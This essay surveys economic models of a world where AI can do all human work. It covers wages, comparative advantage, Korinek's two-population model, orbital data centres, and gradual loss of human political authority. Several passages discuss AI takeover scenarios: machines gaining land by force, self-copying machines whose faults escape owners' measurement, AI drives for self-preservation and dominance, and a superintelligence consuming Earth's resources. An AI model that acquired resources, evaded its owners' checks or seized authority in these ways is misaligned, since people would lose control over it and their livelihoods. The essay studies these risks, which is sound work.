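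A small c is one reason wages could rise for a long time after AI can do all human work, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible. But it expects innovation to run out eventually, because productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, nothing would offset the scarcity of land. Wages could also fall much sooner if AI workers multiplied faster than the railways and factories they need to be productive. The essay puts the chance of wages below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are one author's guesses and don't follow from the formula alone.

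In an economy with only human workers, a wage below subsistence eventually rises, because people die and labour becomes scarcer. With AI workers, wages can stay below that level, because owners can keep the AIs running at any wage that covers the AIs' upkeep, which may be much less than a human needs.

### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. He relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it requires giving up less of other goods than it would for anyone else. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

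In Smith's AI example, a fixed amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI for the appointment therefore loses $1,000 overall, so it makes sense to employ the human doctor, although she is only a fifth as good. Smith argues that this would still hold if AI became cheaper, because a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do.

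Smith's argument requires a constraint that limits AI without limiting humans, a condition that careless versions leave out. Computing power meets this condition because human brains don't use it, but energy and land don't, because humans need them too. Smith accepts that if anyone with enough energy could make more computing power, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. When he reposted the essay two years later, he wrote that the real danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and recommended some legal limit on data centres.

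He doubts that energy is the main bottleneck. By a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little over time, so something else must be making chips harder to produce. This is reasonable evidence about the present but weaker evidence about advanced AI, which by definition could build and run its own chip factories.

Epoch AI replies that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that humans gain enough to live on. The island illustrates this, since humans there have work in every row of the table. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct answer to Smith, argues that employers might not even always want human labour, because most jobs use expensive things besides labour. If AI drives more safely, a company may not let a human drive its van at any wage, because the expected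 damage would exceed what it saved by freeing the AI for other work.

### What happened to horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* revisits the economist Wassily Leontief's 1966 comparison between horses and workers. For centuries new technology left horses with plenty to do. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business but created work for horses carrying goods and passengers locally. Then engines improved until they could replace horses in nearly every job, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak.

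Suppose a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer has three acres to plough in a day and the horse does one of them, the tractor has time to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

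The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed was not enough to stop horses from being replaced. Smith thinks the costs that mattered were urban land for stables and the human time that horses require. An animal with cheap food can therefore still lose out because it needs space, and the same might be true of humans even if AI makes most things cheap for them.

A comment on *what about the horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that factories could mass-produce engines. Simple accounts of comparative advantage assume a fixed number of workers on each side. That assumption fits two countries trading in the short term, but it fits AI only while something limits the supply of computers.

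Unlike humans, horses owned no land and had no votes, and their owners decided how many to breed. But their decline did not require mass slaughter. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent, and many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines. The human population could also fall without a famine if people who could not afford much space had fewer children.

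### If computing power became abundant

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, models what happens when Smith's condition fails. In the model, humans and AI solve problems, each solved problem is worth 1, and an AI working alone solves a fraction z of them. As long as there are more problems than computers to attempt them, computing power has a price of z, and people earn wages because their work saves computer time.

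If there are more computers than problems, the result depends on whether AI can work without humans. If it can, computing power becomes free, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and most income goes to whoever owns the opportunities to solve problems. If a human still has to take part in each job, all the income goes to labour. Garicano's example is radiology. Some AI models beat radiologists on benchmarks by 2017, but demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs in 2025. He attributes this to legal liability and to cases that vary too much for AI to handle alone.

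Entrepreneurs can also turn vague needs into new problems for AI. If preparing a problem costs C, and C is less than z, they keep preparing problems until computing power is scarce again and its price is z − C. With z at 0.9 and C at 0.3, the price settles at 0.6 and wages stay positive. Humans would therefore be displaced as horses were only if AI can work alone, computers outnumber problems, and new problems are too expensive to prepare.

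This strengthens Smith's argument by explaining why computing power might stay scarce however much of it there is. But Garicano's model leaves out land, food and energy, so a positive wage in it may not be enough to live on. The steady supply of new uses for AI that keeps people employed would also encourage companies to build more data centres, which need electricity and land, so the same demand could hold up wages and make necessities more expensive.

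### Korinek's two populations

People have income other than wages, and on the island someone must be collecting all that rent. The economist Anton Korinek built a model in which the owner of the land makes the difference between more humans and none. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines as two populations that both use up goods and both supply labour. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same." The populations change from one period to the next as follows:

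Lₕ′ = Gₕ(xₕ) · Lₕ

Lₘ′ = Gₘ(xₘ) · Lₘ

Lₕ is the human population, Lₘ the machine population, and a prime marks the next period. Each human absorbs an amount xₕ of goods, and Gₕ is the factor by which the human population then grows or shrinks. The subsistence level sₕ is the amount at which Gₕ equals 1, so that numbers hold steady. Machines have a subsistence level sₘ in the same sense. In the simplest version there is one kind of good, and output is

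Y = Tᵅ · (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

T is a fixed factor such as land or energy, Aₕ and Aₘ are the productivities of a human and a machine, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of T. The economy can sustain both populations indefinitely if their combined needs, sₕLₕ + sₘLₘ, equal Y. In a later talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) calls the full set of these combinations the absorption frontier.

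A machine adds to output but also has to be maintained, and it leaves less land for each of the other workers. Starting from an economy of humans alone, machines can raise the largest sustainable number of humans only if

(1 − α) · Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

If α is one half, a machine must produce more than twice as much as a human for each unit of upkeep. A machine that is only slightly more efficient than a human reduces the number of humans the land can support.

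If α is one half, T is 100, and both productivities and human subsistence are 1, the land supports 100 humans without machines. A machine with an upkeep of 0.7 would be more efficient than a human, but it would add only 0.5 to output, so each one would displace some humans. If the upkeep is 0.25, the outcome depends on who receives the rent.

| Humans' share of the land | Humans | Machines | Wage as a share of a human's needs |
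|---|---|---|---|
| All, before machines exist | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| All | 133 | 267 | 25% |
| Five ninths | 100 | 800 | 17% |
| None | 0 | 1,600 | 12.5% |

When humans own all the land, machines increase the human population by a third even though wages halve, because rent covers the three quarters of each person's needs that wages don't. The machines earn exactly enough to cover their upkeep. Korinek says one can think of them either as human property or as free but with no money to spare. If humans own no land, they die out and the economy continues without them. Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers, since machines can produce for other machines.

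He derives an "Iron Law" for the general version, with many goods. If machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and numbers fall toward zero, except in three cases. Humans survive if machines never own property. They also survive if none of the fixed-supply resources used to make human goods is of value to machines, which is resource partitioning in economic terms, or if machines need something that only human labour can produce.

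In the one-good version, humans could also survive by keeping a fixed share of the land. Even if the share were small, their numbers would eventually rise, because total rent grows with the machine economy. They are eliminated in this version because they lose the land, which Korinek suggests might happen in two ways. Machines could accumulate property lawfully by being more productive or more patient than humans, or they could get it outside the market through superior intelligence or force.

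The model also assumes that both populations grow until everyone lives at subsistence, which hasn't been true of rich countries for a long time. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek 2019) includes a variant in which the human population grows at a set rate and is held back only when income falls below subsistence. This seems more realistic, and rich humans can stay rich, but people who lose both their wages and their land are no safer than in the original model.

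### Machines that make too many machines

Owning everything might not be enough to protect human consumption. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy with a fixed supply of electricity. Human consumption falls to zero in their model, even though humans own all the companies and all the electricity, and companies can unplug any machine.

Each machine in the model runs software that decides how much of its output goes into copies of itself, and the rest becomes goods for humans. In the best case, every machine makes exactly one copy, which replaces it when it wears out. But a copying error could produce a few machines that make slightly more than one copy. If buyers can read the software, they will pay nothing for the faulty machines, so companies will give those machines less electricity and the fault will not spread. If buyers can't tell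 the machines apart, the faulty ones will get as much electricity as the others and gradually replace them.

Surprisingly, faulty machines can still spread in the intermediate case, where buyers see a slightly inaccurate measurement of how many copies a machine made. Suppose a faulty machine makes 1.01 copies instead of one, and the measurement can be off by up to 0.1, with large errors rarer than small ones. Only a reading above 1.1 proves a fault. If the probability of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero, the faulty machine gets such a reading about 0.5 percent of the time. Even if buyers then destroy all its copies, the faulty line multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, in each generation. In a thousand generations it would grow more than a hundredfold relative to the others. More accurate measurement doesn't solve the problem, because smaller faults can still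 escape detection. Halving the fault halves its advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter.

Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome in their model is an economy in which machines make only machines. They don't trace how an economy would get there, and they leave out several obvious defences. Humans can't correct the software, and governments can't order inspections. Buyers judge a machine by a single reading, although records covering many generations would presumably expose much smaller faults. The result is best taken as a warning that ownership and market prices don't guarantee control.

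The argument doesn't require machines to want anything. In Ely and Szentes's model, an undetected error is enough, provided machines copy it faithfully. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a related claim that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine* finds this claim uncompelling as it stands.

### Taxes, shared ownership and reserved land

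Moravec thought humans had some breathing room because governments intervene in markets. They could tax robot industries to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Economists have since proposed many such taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists taxes on capital income, wealth, robots and AI chips, and "token taxes" on the use of generative AI models, named after the units of text the models process.

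One reason to move away from taxing wages is that they may become a very small share of income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses a model by Korinek and Lee Lockwood in which the most a government can raise from labour falls toward zero as capital's share of income approaches one. In the model's final stage, AI both produces and consumes, and the government must decide how much of its capital to "harvest" for humans. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that taxing AI becomes optimal once office and other cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. That rule suits an earlier stage than the one Moravec feared, when manual work still pays.

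On the island, a tax on land rent could feed everyone. With 400 workers, total rent is $4 million. The land that feeds the 100 humans rents for $2 million, and their wages cover half of that, so a 25 percent tax pays the rest. With 10,000 workers, the tax has to be 49 percent. The rate approaches 50 percent as the number of workers grows but never passes it, because the humans need half the land. If they needed 1 percent of the land, a 1 percent tax would always be enough. Land is also better to tax than chips or robots, because taxing it doesn't reduce the supply.

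This remedy assumes that a government can collect the tax and will spend it on people who no longer contribute much to the economy. The payments also have to rise with prices. A grant of $10,000 a year would close the gap at 400 workers but only about a tenth of the gap at 10,000 workers. Korinek proposes a regular subsistence income for this purpose, which technology might make cheaper to provide.

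Another approach is to give people the capital. Epoch AI points out that people with dividends need not be poor even if wages fall below subsistence. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such policies, covers national investment funds and "windfall clauses", which commit companies to sharing exceptionally large profits. It also describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for taxes that would give the public part-ownership of generative AI companies.

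The kind of assets people own matters as much as the amount. Shares in AI companies may pay well while chips are scarce. But once anyone can build more machines, competition pushes the machines' earnings down toward the cost of their upkeep, as in Korinek's table, and the income goes to the owners of resources that nobody can make more of. A public fund meant to protect people permanently should therefore hold land and energy sources as well as technology shares. The fund also depends on the machines serving their owners, which they don't do in Ely and Szentes's economy.

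Lastly, the law could keep some land and energy out of the bidding. Korinek calls this a "human reservation" and describes it as restricted property rights for humans. The obvious restriction is a ban on selling, because a sale that looks attractive today could be ruinous later. The island's rents rise fivefold as the number of workers grows from 400 to 10,000. If land prices rose in step, a family that had sold its plot early and kept the cash could buy back only a fifth of it. Smith's limits on data centres would instead cap what AI can use, without assigning land to anyone.

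A reservation protects people without anyone having to calculate the right tax or subsidy, but it works only if the law sets aside the right things. Farmland is of little use if AI owners can outbid farmers for water and fertiliser. Energy is harder to reserve than land because people use it up, so they would need a permanent right to a yearly supply. The reservation must also hold as the reserved resources become more valuable to others. On the island, the land that feeds one person rents for half a year's wage at the start and for fifty years' wages at the end. Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, since societies have rarely let a few owners take everything. According to the reply to him, this is a prediction about politics rather than an economic argument, and it leaves open who would enforce the limits against the richest bidders.

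## The case that humans and AI would live off different places and materials

A human reservation would need little enforcement if AI had no use for anything inside it, and some writers expect roughly that. Computers and robots don't eat or breathe, and they can work in places that would kill a person, some of which get much more sunlight than farmland does. If AI systems settled there, humans would not have to outbid or fight them, because the two would be partitioning resources, as *P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria* did with bacteria and yeast.

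### What each side needs

In 2015 the Croatian software entrepreneur Zeljko Svedic argued that species mostly fight over resources, and that a superintelligence would need different ones from ours. It could settle in deserts, in the deep ocean or in space. Polar cold would help cool it, constant sunlight would power it, and a vacuum is good for making electronics. A journey of centuries to another star would hardly matter to something that doesn't age. The table extends his comparison.

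| | Humans | Computers and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, plus fuel and electricity | Electricity from any source |
| Temperature | Mild, or a heated or cooled shelter | Chips tolerate 80°C or so; cold surroundings make cooling easier |
| Air | Oxygen at close to normal pressure | None, though on the ground moving air carries off heat |
| Water | For drinking and, above all, for crops | For cooling and chip-making on the ground; none for cooling in orbit |
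| Building materials | Carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus for bodies; wood, concrete, steel and copper for buildings and machines | Silicon, aluminium, copper, gold, gallium, tantalum and others |
| Location | Land with mild weather and enough rain | Flat, dry, sunny land, or orbit |

Humans and AI differ most in the air and temperature they need. Copper appears in both columns, and the entries in the energy row overlap more than they seem to, because growing wheat for food and generating solar electricity both require sunlit land.

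The World of Weird Things blog post *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015) objected that humans already control the space and energy an AI would need, so the AI would have to deal with us before it could leave. According to the post, an uncooperative AI would be more likely to end up in conflict with humans than apart from them. A case for partitioning therefore has to explain how AI would get from the places humans control to places of its own.

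### Companies that move away

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a future in which voters keep the market under control, five years before Hans Moravec warned that robot industries could outbid humans in a free market. In this future, the first fully automated companies grow out of existing firms in ordinary industrial districts. Once they need no human workers, they look for cheaper sites, including places that people find too hot, cold, dry, poisonous or remote.

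Later, companies move into space because governments tax large, dangerous plants on Earth heavily and competition forces companies into ever bigger research projects. Sending machines is fairly cheap because a sunlit vacuum is harmless to electronics, though deadly to living tissue. A small "seed" landed on an asteroid can use local material and energy to build a facility of almost any size. The facility may then exchange little with its parent company except product designs and news of what customers want.

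Human voters maintain this arrangement. Robots never get the vote, each company has something like corporate law built into its motives, and taxes on the companies fund pensions for nearly everyone. People may turn themselves into machines, but they must then give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth, and they are paid enough to set up a home in space. Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes", a term he also uses for company divisions whose parent firms have failed.

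Moravec did not expect the separation to be permanent. Exes pay no taxes to humans, the former companies among them gradually alter the laws built into them, and all of them develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". An entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", with its matter and energy put to another's use, and Moravec thought this might be routine for humans who stay on Earth too long. He suggests that law-abiding companies could help defend the planet, but their side would be growing more slowly. In his account, the vacuum makes it possible for machines to leave and taxes give them a reason to, but neither stops them from coming back.

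### Bardi's treeline

*The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay that the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, first presents the harshest conclusion from Gause's law. Solar panels for AI systems and crops for humans would both take up land, so humans risk being "paneled out". In the extreme case, panels cover the whole planet and nothing biological survives.

Bardi thinks a boundary like the treeline on a mountain could keep humans and AI from competing for the same land. Trees usually outcompete grasses by shading them, but above a certain height trees can't move nutrients properly between roots and leaves, so grasses grow there without competition from them. Solar panels do best in deserts like the Sahara, the Atacama and the Gobi, where few people have ever lived. They do worse in monsoon belts, near the poles, on cloudy coasts and in rainforests, where cloud removes 40 to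 60 percent of the light. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people.

Those regions could still produce some power, so Bardi's argument depends mainly on his next claim, that AI would find something better than deserts. A panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Bardi puts the effective advantage at ten to fifteen times, which is probably too high. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a panel in a well-chosen orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Even at that lower ratio, someone with a limited number of panels would want them in orbit.

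The treeline comparison is misleading in one respect, because trees can't live above it, whereas a solar panel in a rainforest still works at about half strength. Panels would stay out of the rainforest only because they produce more power elsewhere, and that protects the forest only while there are too few panels to fill the better sites.

Bardi also expects humans to lose some of what they have now. AI would still need minerals. Some might come from the Moon, Mars or asteroids, but Earth's geology has concentrated useful ores, and he expects AI to mine whatever people have left. Humans would be "mined out" and would recycle the ruins of the present civilisation, with simpler technology and a smaller population. He hopes that AI would still value Earth's living things, perhaps as a source of organic compounds, and would stabilise the climate to protect them. Tilman's model allows for the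 danger to humans, because two populations can share one resource without trouble while one starves the other by using up a second. Humans and AI could therefore agree on how to share sunlight and still compete for copper.

### The separation equilibrium

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a 2025 forum post by mkualquiera, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. It predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would come to value things humans have no use for, and would gain less and less from taking part in human markets. The ASI would move to orbital platforms, asteroids or the deep ocean. People would go back to trading food, crafts and care with one another, and their descendants might feel as if superintelligence had never happened.

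The post's practical advice is to let a superintelligence leave the human economy. If governments forced it to stay, it would have to live on resources that humans value, and it would compete with humans for them instead of leaving peacefully.

One reader doubted that humans would survive long enough to see the equilibrium, because a superintelligence still working out how to live elsewhere might block the sunlight over the whole planet for "a year or ten" to increase its computing power. The author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous, with no guarantee of getting through it safely. The author also accepted the reader's other point, that people would then gain little from building a superintelligence.

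Another reader observed that, starting from Earth, it is harder to get materials from space than from Earth. The author replied that it is not much harder. Earth makes up only 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass, and humans need only make it slightly more trouble to take apart than the rest "to buy time". That percentage makes the argument look stronger than it is, because nearly all the mass is hydrogen and helium in the Sun. Earth has about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets. The asteroid belt has only about 3 percent of the Moon's mass, although that is still vastly more than people have ever mined.

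The author lists conditions under which separation would fail, including the superintelligence running short of resources early on, before it has developed alternatives. Any AI would begin in roughly this position, so the prediction of separation depends on how quickly and cheaply machines can move off the planet.

### Computing in orbit in late 2026

Companies have begun to put AI chips in space, on a very small scale. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centres, on a 60-kilogram satellite. The next month it used the chip to train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, according to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race*. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run a model made by Alibaba. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a prototype satellite that it had built with the satellite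 company Planet for Project Suncatcher (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips. It is meant to test how the chips withstand the stress of launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*.

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to satellites, approved SpaceX's Starmind, a network of up to a million computing satellites. SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC granted only part of the application and deferred the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital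 Compute*, 2026). Each satellite will be 70 to 75 metres long, and they will orbit at heights of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). On 1 December Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites, which could also go into other companies' satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

Blue Origin has proposed 51,600 satellites, and Starcloud has also applied to the FCC. The Secure World Foundation, which works on keeping space usable, says companies hope to start deploying such networks as early as 2027. S&P Global (2026) counts about 17,000 satellites of all kinds now in orbit. It also cites experts who warn that the filings may not match what companies launch. *Number of Active Data Centers in Space* (2026), from the consultancy ABI Research, forecasts at most 18,600 computing satellites by 2035,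 with a combined 1.54 gigawatts. SpaceX's deadline for that year implies 100,000 satellites from that company alone.

Humans also have interests in the space near Earth. Many of these satellites would share the orbits that follow the line between day and night, where sunlight is almost continuous, so collisions are a serious worry. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval because of the harm to telescopes and the night sky. The FCC had said in its ruling that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction.

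### What it costs to leave the ground

Forethought compares the five-year cost of a one-gigawatt data centre in different places. Chips and other computing hardware account for $25.6 billion of the cost in each place.

| Where and how | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar panels and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion |
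| Orbit, at $250 per kilogram launched | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, at $100 per kilogram, with somewhat lighter equipment | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, at $50 per kilogram, with much lighter equipment | $30.3 billion |

Launching a kilogram into orbit costs about $1,500 today. To reach $100, SpaceX would have to fly each of its Starship rockets about ten times. By early 2026 it had reused a booster but had not yet caught or reflown an upper stage. Forethought expects orbital data centres to be a negligible share of computing before 2030. It thinks they could make up much of the computing capacity companies build later in the 2030s, assuming AI doesn't transform the economy first. *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, also finds that orbital data centres remain more expensive than those on the ground in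 the near term.

SpaceX's own figures are higher. Space Connect summarises them as a million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne supporting 100 kilowatts of computing, which adds 100 gigawatts annually. At 200 tonnes per rocket, that would take 5,000 launches a year, or about 14 a day, each carrying 20 megawatts of computing. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches carry about 4 gigawatts, or less than 4 megawatts each.

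Fuel would not be much of an obstacle. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch. A 20-megawatt cargo would collect as much energy as that methane holds in about a month, and a 4-megawatt cargo would take about five months.

Failures are a bigger expense, because nobody will be there to replace broken parts. Chips wear out, other parts fail, and a particle of radiation can cause a short circuit inside a chip. Forethought assumes that these failures destroy 9 percent of the computing power each year, which would leave about 62 percent (0.91⁵) working after five years. The actual rate is uncertain, which is one reason Google's test is useful.

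### Getting rid of heat

People often describe space as a good place to cool computers because it is cold. But a vacuum is also an excellent insulator, as the walls of a thermos flask show. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose it only as infrared radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a flat panel radiates from its two faces:

P = 2εσAT⁴

A is the area of one face in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

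A panel with an emissivity of 0.9 at 300 kelvins (27°C), turned edge-on to the Sun, radiates 2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or about 827 watts, per square metre from its two faces. In low orbit, each square metre also absorbs about 115 watts of infrared from Earth, so the net loss is about 710 watts. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so 100 kilowatts of computing needs 100,000/710, or about 140 square metres of panel. Running the panel at 77°C would halve the area, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of the temperature in kelvins.

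The radiators would need less than half the area of the solar array, which would cover about 330 square metres if it turned 22 percent of the sunlight into electricity. Area is therefore no great problem, but weight could be. Forethought thinks new carbon-fibre radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, so shedding 100 kilowatts would take 280 to 590 kilograms of them. SpaceX's target is 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite, so the radiators alone would take up between a quarter and three fifths of the weight, leaving the rest for chips, solar panels and everything else. Radiators like those on the International Space Station, which shed about 13 watts per kilogram, would weigh nearly eight tonnes. Nobody has yet deployed the lighter kind at the scale an orbital data centre would need.

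Physics doesn't rule out the move to space, and the price may become competitive within a decade. This is stronger evidence for partitioning than Svedic or Moravec had, and the best currently available.

### Growing up on Earth

So far, everything in orbit has come from Earth. Elon Musk has said that launching 100 gigawatts of AI satellites a year would first require factories on Earth to make 100 gigawatts of AI chips, according to the satellite news service SatNews (2026). Forethought thinks that by the time Starship is ready, chip production may limit orbital computing more than rockets do. It cites forecasts that companies will build perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2030, over sixty times what ABI Research expects to be in orbit in 2035.

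An AI population would first grow on Earth, where humans live, and would probably need more from it while preparing to leave. Moravec's seed factories would shorten this stage, but nobody has built anything that can turn an asteroid into computers.

Dependence on Earth might also make AI behave better for a time. The blogger dnhkng describes an early "vulnerable period" in which a superintelligence needs working human supply chains and gains far more computing power by cooperating than by attacking. That seems plausible while people still run the mines and chip factories, but dnhkng acknowledges that the dynamics change afterwards. The machines would then need humans less but might still be mostly on Earth, and this combination is the most serious problem for the partitioning view.

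### Whether a better place protects the worse one

Even if advanced AI gets into space and finds it better in every way, it might still use Earth as well. Suppose a gigawatt of computing earns $45 billion over five years. At Forethought's middle estimate for orbit, the owner would make a profit of $10 billion there, compared with about $7 billion on the ground with a grid connection. An owner with only enough chips for one gigawatt would put them in orbit, but an owner who could get any number of chips would build in both places, because both are profitable.

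A preference for space therefore spares land on Earth only while a shortage of something else keeps AI from filling both. Chips might be scarce enough for some years. But advanced AI can, by definition, expand its own supply chain, and each new factory would ease the shortage that protects the land.

The ecologists' test for lasting coexistence, whether each population can increase when it is rare, supports the same conclusion. AI could use nearly all the places humans can, including Belgium for a robot factory, as well as many where humans could barely support themselves, such as asteroids. When two populations' ranges overlap this way, the one with the narrower range survives in the long run only if it is the stronger competitor inside that range or can keep the other out. The yeast in Gause's tube gave *P. bursaria* a food supply that *P. caudatum* couldn't easily take over. Cloudy farmland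 doesn't give humans similar protection, unless it is too expensive for machines to use.

Until then, a bigger habitat delays competition, and the length of the delay depends on the growth rate. The Sun's output is 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 31 doublings. If AI collected as much energy as falls on Earth and then doubled its collection every two years, it would need all of the Sun's output 62 years later. In an application that the FCC (2026) quotes, SpaceX calls its satellites the "first step" toward a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power". Such a civilisation would have to decide whether to leave a gap in its collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth.

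Law can keep AI off the ground on Earth where distance alone can't. In the example above, a tax of $9 billion on each gigawatt built on the ground would make even the cheapest ground option, with its own solar panels and gas, run at a loss, so nobody would build there however many chips they had. The same pressure drove Moravec's companies off the planet, and today's companies are responding to a mild form of it. According to Forethought, part of the attraction of orbit is that it avoids the permits and the waits of several years for a grid connection that slow down data centres on Earth.

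## The case that political authority is the decisive resource

A tax of $9 billion per gigawatt would keep data centres off the ground only if some government could impose and collect it. Land-rent taxes and legal reservations for humans also depend on a government that can enforce them. On one view, political authority is the resource that matters most, because whoever sets the rules also divides up the energy, the land and everything else. Authority here means the power to make decisions that others have to follow, whether by passing a law, granting a mining permit or giving orders to the police.

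Authority is a means of interference competition, as stones are for the desert ants. A farmer with legal title to a field can keep it even if a data centre would earn more from the land. Humans who kept political authority could likewise hold on to resources that AI would use more productively. If they lost it, ownership might not help them, since property rights are rules that someone has to enforce.

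### A resource that growth does not enlarge

When Gause doubled the bacteria in his tubes, the populations that ate them roughly doubled. Political authority can't grow that way. If a parliament expands from 100 seats to 200, a party with 51 percent of the seats still outvotes a party with 49 percent. One side can gain a larger share only if another loses some, and a shift of two percentage points can decide who makes all the laws.

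*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people could lose out to AI. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people direct all the spending in a $100 trillion economy, which then grows tenfold as AI systems come to direct 80 percent of it. People now direct $200 trillion, twice as much as before, but most of the economy no longer serves purposes they chose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, since people who have lost their say over the rules can't stop others from bidding up the price of food.

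Authority is often easier to share than seats in a parliament. Constitutions can give different bodies final authority over different subjects, and courts can protect a minority that loses every election. These arrangements resemble resource partitioning, but they last only as long as someone enforces them. Authority also depends on other resources, because a group that controls most of the weapons and power stations can often rewrite the rules. An AI system strong enough to take what it wanted would not need to win votes. The case that authority is decisive is therefore strongest for the period before AI could win by force, while human decisions still determine how much land, energy and independence it gets.

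### Why states and companies serve people

People influence governments and companies openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because governments and companies can't function without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. A company that ignored people would have few customers and no staff. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour.

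States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces staffed by people who can refuse orders.

AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' taxes and cooperation. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, a government would lose little revenue by neglecting its people's health and education. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers who might disobey, and could stop a protest before it grew. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws, until citizens needed AI to understand the rules they lived under. This could happen without anyone planning it, since a government might automate because its rivals do,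 or because software costs less than officials and doesn't take bribes. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

The usual remedies for lost wages could add to the problem. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, as Korinek and others propose, people come to rely on its payments when it no longer needs their taxes.

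Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest real comparison. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments answer less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. *Position*, the paper on token taxes, adds that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Moravec drew nearly the opposite lesson in 1993, when he offered Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as models for a population living off automated industry because they had spread their oil wealth widely within a generation.

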